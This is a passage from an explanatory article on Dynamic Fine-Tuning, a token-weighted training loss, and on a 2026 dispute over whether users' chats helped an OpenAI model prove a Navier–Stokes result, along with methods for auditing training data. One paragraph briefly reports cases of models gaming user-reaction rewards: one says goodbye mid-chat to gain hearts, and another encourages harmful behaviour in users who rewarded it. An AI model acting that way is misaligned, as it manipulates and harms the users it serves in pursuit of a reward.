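`token loss = -weight * ln(p), where weight = p`

The software treats the weight as a fixed number during each step, so the model can't lower its loss just by shrinking the weight. The change takes one line of code.

The model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability `p`, ordinary fine-tuning raises its score in proportion to `1 - p`, and DFT raises it in proportion to `p * (1 - p)`.

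| Probability of the training token | Ordinary push | Push with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient on a token's score never exceeds 1, even when `1/p` is very large. DFT mainly changes which tokens the model learns from. With DFT, the model learns almost nothing from tokens it gives a very low probability, and learns most from those it gives a probability of about 50%.

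The team fine-tuned five models on 100,000 maths problems with solutions. The table shows their average scores on five maths tests.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

Weighting individual tokens was essential. When Wu and colleagues instead weighted each whole reply by its probability, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.8, slightly lower than before training. The probability of a long reply is the product of many numbers below 1, so the weights were too small for the model to learn much.

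DFT did badly at teaching models facts. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. If a model hasn't learned an answer, it assigns that answer a low probability, so DFT gives it a low weight.

### When the model needs to learn something new

Later tests confirmed both the gains in maths and this weakness. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a loss essentially equivalent to DFT's and found that its success depended on how well the model could already predict the training replies.

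| Subject | Average token probability before training | Score after ordinary fine-tuning | Score with the DFT-like loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | About 0.50 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | About 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The maths and medicine scores are for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and the puzzle scores are for the general model Qwen2.5 7B. The puzzles involve words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, and the model trained with the DFT-like loss solved none of them. When models were trained on general instructions, ordinary fine-tuning worked better for the 3-billion-parameter model, but the DFT-like loss improved relative to it as model size increased to 14 billion parameters.

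A developer can therefore measure the average probability the model assigns to the training replies before choosing a loss. This average is only a guide, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

Results for code are less consistent. Wu and colleagues found that DFT improved coding, but Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that it did so for only one of three models. Qwen3 4B's average coding score was 45.7 after ordinary fine-tuning but 40.0 after DFT, almost the same as before training. The two teams used different training data, and the second team trained only a small set of added parameters. In maths, DFT still clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on all three models.

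On their artificial maths problems, Liu and colleagues found that DFT did better than ordinary fine-tuning when there were too few examples for the difficulty of the problems, but ordinary fine-tuning did better once there were enough. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) reports that for models already trained to follow instructions, developers need to change the training replies as well as the loss.

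Token weights also can't make up for replies that don't suit the model. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) compared different solutions to the same maths problems and found that solutions with high reward scores made small models worse at maths, with both ordinary fine-tuning and DFT. A developer who upsamples replies by reward score could therefore harm a small model even if every reply is correct.

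### Loss of variety

Multiplying the loss by a token's probability creates a feedback loop. A likely token gets more weight, which makes it more likely still. In the earlier example, the better conversations answer directly instead of opening with "Great question!" and have 36% of the weight, so ordinary training settles on a direct answer 36% of the time. With DFT, the average push on the score for a direct answer is:

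`0.36 * p * (1 - p) - 0.64 * p * (1 - p) = -0.28 * p * (1 - p)`

This is negative whenever `p` is between 0 and 1, so with enough training the model would always say "Great question!" If the developer gave the better conversations more than half of the weight, the model would instead always answer directly. Fine-tuning may stop long before the model uses only one opening, but it moves the model in that direction.

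Measurements of real models show the same tendency. *PriFT* (2026) found that DFT moved models further from their pretrained behaviour than ordinary fine-tuning did, and pushed the probabilities of already likely tokens closer to 1. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that models trained with DFT kept drifting away from their starting point.

One solution is to calculate the weights with a model that stays fixed during training. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model, which also receives extra information that the model in training doesn't see. It reports better results in maths and code than ordinary fine-tuning and other token-weighting methods.

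However, Wu and colleagues found that DFT also left more of the training tokens with very low probabilities, mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let". This suggests that the model had stopped fitting the exact phrasing of the training replies.

A maths test can't show whether this loss of variety is a problem, because a model that always solves an equation the same way can still get full marks. But someone who asks for ten bakery slogans would notice if they all sounded alike. The feedback loop comes from weights that depend on the model's own confidence. A fixed weight of 5 on good conversations shifts the balance between openings but doesn't by itself eliminate the less common one.

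### Traits that spread beyond their subject

Training on a narrow subject can affect unrelated abilities, sometimes for the better. Li and colleagues tested their maths models on general knowledge, reasoning and school science. Ordinary fine-tuning on maths raised Qwen3 4B's average score on these tests from 43.9 to 48.2, while DFT raised it to 45.6. Both methods also improved the other two models. The models had little previous training in answering questions, so part of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer.

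Unwanted habits can spread too. In Peng and colleagues' work, a few complaints about justified refusals led a reward model to score refusals lower in general. Meta's reward for predicted hearts led a model to say goodbye in the middle of a chat.

But a trait doesn't always spread. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings, and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in the few users who rewarded it, because background information let the model distinguish them from the rest. Similarly, OpenChat's labels helped keep GPT-3.5's weaker style out of replies with the GPT-4 marker.

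The examples from Peng, Meta and Williams involve rewards based on users' reactions, so they are only indirect evidence about upsampled conversations. They do suggest that a model is more likely to use a habit only in the subject where it learned it if something in the conversation shows where the habit belongs. A developer who upsamples a few hundred excellent but very formal legal answers could test this by checking whether the model also writes more formal birthday messages.

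## Whether one user's conversations can teach a model a new result

In September 2026, two mathematicians publicly asked whether unpublished work they had shared with OpenAI's products had helped a later model make a closely related discovery. The public evidence doesn't settle either case.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. A Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million award, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased model constructed a swirl of fluid that shrinks and speeds up while a smooth outside force acts on it. GPT-6 Astra then checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable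 mathematics.

The night before, Scientific American reported, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. His co-author was Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who took part in a personal capacity. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to extend a line of research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Willison (2026) writes that they worked for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's.

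Buckmaster had asked OpenAI on 6 September whether its model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions that contained all the pair's drafts. By his account, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but gave no answer about training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* also quotes Buckmaster, who accused nobody, as saying, "I do not know whether our data was used."

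OpenAI said in its post that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it added that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data (data without names and account details) from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening, OpenAI told The New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

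| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | Start of the two months in OpenAI's denial |
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training the new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and sets the model to work |
| 5 September | The model finds the proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster and OpenAI talk |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish |
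| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof and its first account |
| 9 September | OpenAI issues the stronger denial |

The two months include the breakthrough and everything Buckmaster typed into Codex afterwards, but leave out most of the project, when the pair worked through the literature and improved preliminary results. The denial also covers only Buckmaster's Codex prompts, not Alpöge's prompts or anything either of them typed into ChatGPT.

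OpenAI's two statements are therefore compatible, because data from before July could have helped improve the model even if nothing Buckmaster typed later did. In the quoted denial, OpenAI doesn't explain the two-month limit. User data may take longer than that to reach a training run, for example, but then older prompts could still have been included. If OpenAI never trained on the account, a denial without a time limit would have been simpler. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* notes that it is unclear whether Buckmaster had a personal account or a business account, which OpenAI excludes from training by default.

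OpenAI began training on 28 August, but it could have collected the data months earlier. The date therefore doesn't show that OpenAI used data from after the pair's result, though Buckmaster took it as an admission that it did.

The proofs don't settle the matter either. OpenAI says they differ significantly, and its model's result for the Euler equations needed no outside force, unlike the pair's. But according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts and reports, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Alpöge's first impression was that it was closer to another Euler proof the pair had than to the one they published.

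The method's origins were public. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that OpenAI's paper cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's research, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Two groups that start from the same papers may well arrive at similar proofs. OpenAI also gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow an outside force, so the agents didn't need anyone's chats to consider those versions.

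The two sides also disagreed about credit, which has no bearing on what the model learned. Buckmaster says OpenAI proposed a joint arrangement that would have left Alpöge off the paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. OpenAI says it offered to release the results together and recognise the pair's priority, and Bubeck called the allegations circulating online false.

### An earlier case in group theory

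Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, raised a similar question about an earlier OpenAI result. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had constructed the first non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that mathematicians can't approximate with rearrangements of finite sets. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* reports that Thom and a colleague had been using ChatGPT to work on closely related mathematics in the months before. Thom asked OpenAI whether the chats had entered the training data and, separately, whether the model could read them while it worked. Notebookcheck reports that Thom considers OpenAI's answer about training misleading and that OpenAI had not publicly responded to his posts. Here too, the model could have drawn on public work, because the decisive step built on methods Thom had published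 with Gábor Kun.

### Four routes from a chat to a discovery

A model might memorize the text of a chat and reproduce a formula or a paragraph from someone's draft. It might learn only the idea, which would make it more likely to try the same construction but describe it in different words. The chats, together with millions of others, might also have made it slightly better at long proofs in general. Or the model may have learned nothing from the chats, and people who heard about the work in some other way asked the model to work on the problem.

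Who deserves credit depends on which of these routes led to the result. If the model reproduced a decisive idea from its training data, the people who had that idea have a strong claim to recognition. If training only improved the model's general skill, they have hardly more claim than any other user whose chats were in the data.

In the Navier–Stokes case, there is direct evidence only for the last route. OpenAI says it began its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumour was badly garbled. The posts that eChai Ventures collected include versions in which Anthropic had solved Navier–Stokes, and one that involved a different Millennium problem.

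Even a wrong rumour can be useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unfixed flaw can be enough for someone to send agents looking for it. Few organisations would spend millions of dollars on a problem they thought hopeless, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives "millions of dollars" as OpenAI's estimate of what the search cost. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

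A rumour could also have included a hint about the method. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had chosen its path partly because of rumours about a strategy, but called the insinuation about training unfair. OpenAI mentions no such hint in its account, and says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the agents had succeeded with the Euler equations.

### How large a dose one user supplies

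How much a model could learn from one user's chats depends on where they enter training. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher's chats contain one million tokens, about 750,000 words. A company might include them once in a pretraining run of 20 trillion tokens, or in a fine-tuning set of one billion. If it gives them a weight of 10 in fine-tuning, their share, counting in millions of tokens, is:

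`(1 * 10) / (1 * 10 + 999 * 1) = 10 / 1,009`

| Stage | Weight of the chats | Share of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 0.000005% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | About 1% |

The share in fine-tuning is 20,000 times as large as in pretraining, even before any extra weight.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted texts of about 100 tokens into web data in their Hubble experiments, which give a rough idea of the effect in pretraining. A 100-token passage that appears once in 20 trillion tokens makes up a fortieth as much of the data as a single inserted copy did in Hubble's larger collection. Even at that larger share, a test based on the model's loss barely distinguished texts inserted once from texts never inserted. This suggests that a model would be unlikely to recite a passage that appeared only once in the researcher's chats.

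But researchers often put the same draft into a coding assistant many times. If the million tokens were 100 versions of one 10,000-token draft, each passage would make up the same share of the training data as a passage that appeared two or three times in Hubble's. The loss test could detect four copies of some kinds of text, though not reliably. Hubble's largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorise more, so this comparison may underestimate what a commercial model would retain. However, a developer who removed near-duplicates would eliminate most of the copies.

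In fine-tuning, a model can memorise distinctive passages from a 0.1% share of the data, especially if it trains on the data several times. A weight of 10 probably raises the risk. The user's words usually have a weight of zero, so the risk depends heavily on whether the assistant restated the argument in its reply.

Reinforcement learning uses even less of the conversation, but the request alone can reveal an idea. If a company turned "Use this spiralling flow to finish the proof of Lemma 7" into a practice problem, the model would repeatedly try the researcher's construction. Barbero, Gu and colleagues found that this kind of training can make a model more likely to produce the questions it practised on, but they did not find that the model learns new mathematical ideas from them.

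The published experiments measure recall of wording and simple facts, such as a person's birth date, not how many exposures a model needs to learn a new mathematical construction. A small model can fail to learn anything from a source that appears rarely in its training data, but a large model that has already learned the surrounding mathematics might need only one good sentence to learn the construction.

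A large search can also make a weak memory matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agent in 100,000 would think of the decisive construction unaided. If 10,000 agents work independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is:

`1 - (1 - 1/100,000)^10,000 = 9.5%`

If a faint trace of someone's drafts raised the rate to one in 1,000, the chance would be over 99.99%. A test of single answers could easily miss this, since the model would still fail to mention the construction 999 times out of 1,000. A published paper or general improvements to the model could raise the rate just as much, so the calculation isn't evidence that OpenAI's model learned from the pair's chats. It only shows that this is possible even if the chats were a small part of the training data.

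### Checking the training records

The company could settle such a case most easily by checking whether the chats were in the training data. It could look up the account's type and settings, then trace any data from the account through the datasets for each training stage. If none of the account's data was there, that would rule out all three routes that involve training.

De-identification makes this harder, because it may remove the link between an account and its text. But the researchers could still give the company their drafts, and the company could search its training data for matching runs of, say, 13 words. Anyone can run this search on Olmo 3's training data, which is public. For a closed model, the company would have to run the search or let an independent auditor do it.

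A search for exact words would miss a summary or a rewritten version. It would also have to cover the training data of any earlier models that generated text to train the new one, since a user's idea could reach the new model through that text. A match would show that the training data included the draft, but not that the draft had helped.

Public documents are much too general to show whether one person's drafts were in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under EU law, describes types and quantities of data. Astra is also not the model that found the Navier–Stokes proof.

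### Retraining without the chats

Only an experiment can show whether the chats made a difference. The company would train a second model on the same data without them, then give both models the same problem. If both usually found the proof, the chats weren't necessary.

One search with each model would prove little, because luck plays a large part. If the original model succeeded in 30% of searches and the retrained one in 20%, an auditor would need about 290 searches with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $6.5 million per search, this would cost nearly $3.8 billion, excluding the cost of retraining.

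A version that takes less compute would start from a copy of the model saved before the chats entered training, and repeat only the later stages. The auditor could compare how often the two models propose the decisive construction, instead of waiting for complete proofs. This would work well if the chats were in fine-tuning. If they were in the early part of pretraining, the auditor would have to repeat nearly the whole run, and smaller models might not reproduce the effect.

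### Membership tests and planted markers

A membership test, like the loss comparison in the Hubble experiments, needs the model's probabilities but not its training data. It is nearly useless for a single passage that appears only as often as expected in pretraining. When a passage appeared once in Hubble's larger collection, the test was right only 54% of the time.

Testing many passages together can give a clearer answer. If the auditor compared 1,000 passages from the drafts with 1,000 unseen ones and got 54% again, chance alone would produce a result that high only about once in a thousand tries. That figure assumes the passages are independent, but passages from one mathematician's drafts share notation and often whole sentences. Good comparison texts are also hard to find, because later drafts may be clearer and so easier to predict, and earlier ones may overlap with published papers.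 The auditor would also need the version of the model that found the proof, because any later version could have learned the result from the published papers.

Users can set up a cleaner test by planting a marker, such as a random string of words, in their chats. Later they check whether the model gives the marker a higher probability than 999 other strings that they made in the same way but never used. If the model had not trained on any of the strings, the marker would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so a first-place ranking is good evidence that the model trained on it.

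If the marker doesn't come first, that proves little, because the developer's filters may have removed it as gibberish or a possible password, or the model may have trained on it only once and forgotten it. Markers also have to be added before the chats enter training, so they can't help with a dispute that has already begun.

Some drafts accidentally contain words that could help trace them. Alpöge mentioned that the pair had made up private joke names based on the construction in one of their Euler proofs. If one of these names appeared in another group's proof, it would be strong evidence that text had leaked. But a model could use the same idea without the name, and someone who had heard about the work could repeat the name to the model.

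To investigate that last possibility, an auditor would need the prompts and the agents' messages. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. An auditor could search the 2.7 million messages that its agents exchanged about Navier–Stokes for when the decisive construction first came up, and check whether that was after a person gave a hint or an agent opened one of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. If an agent proposed it without either, the auditor couldn't tell from the messages whether the idea was new or something the model remembered from training.
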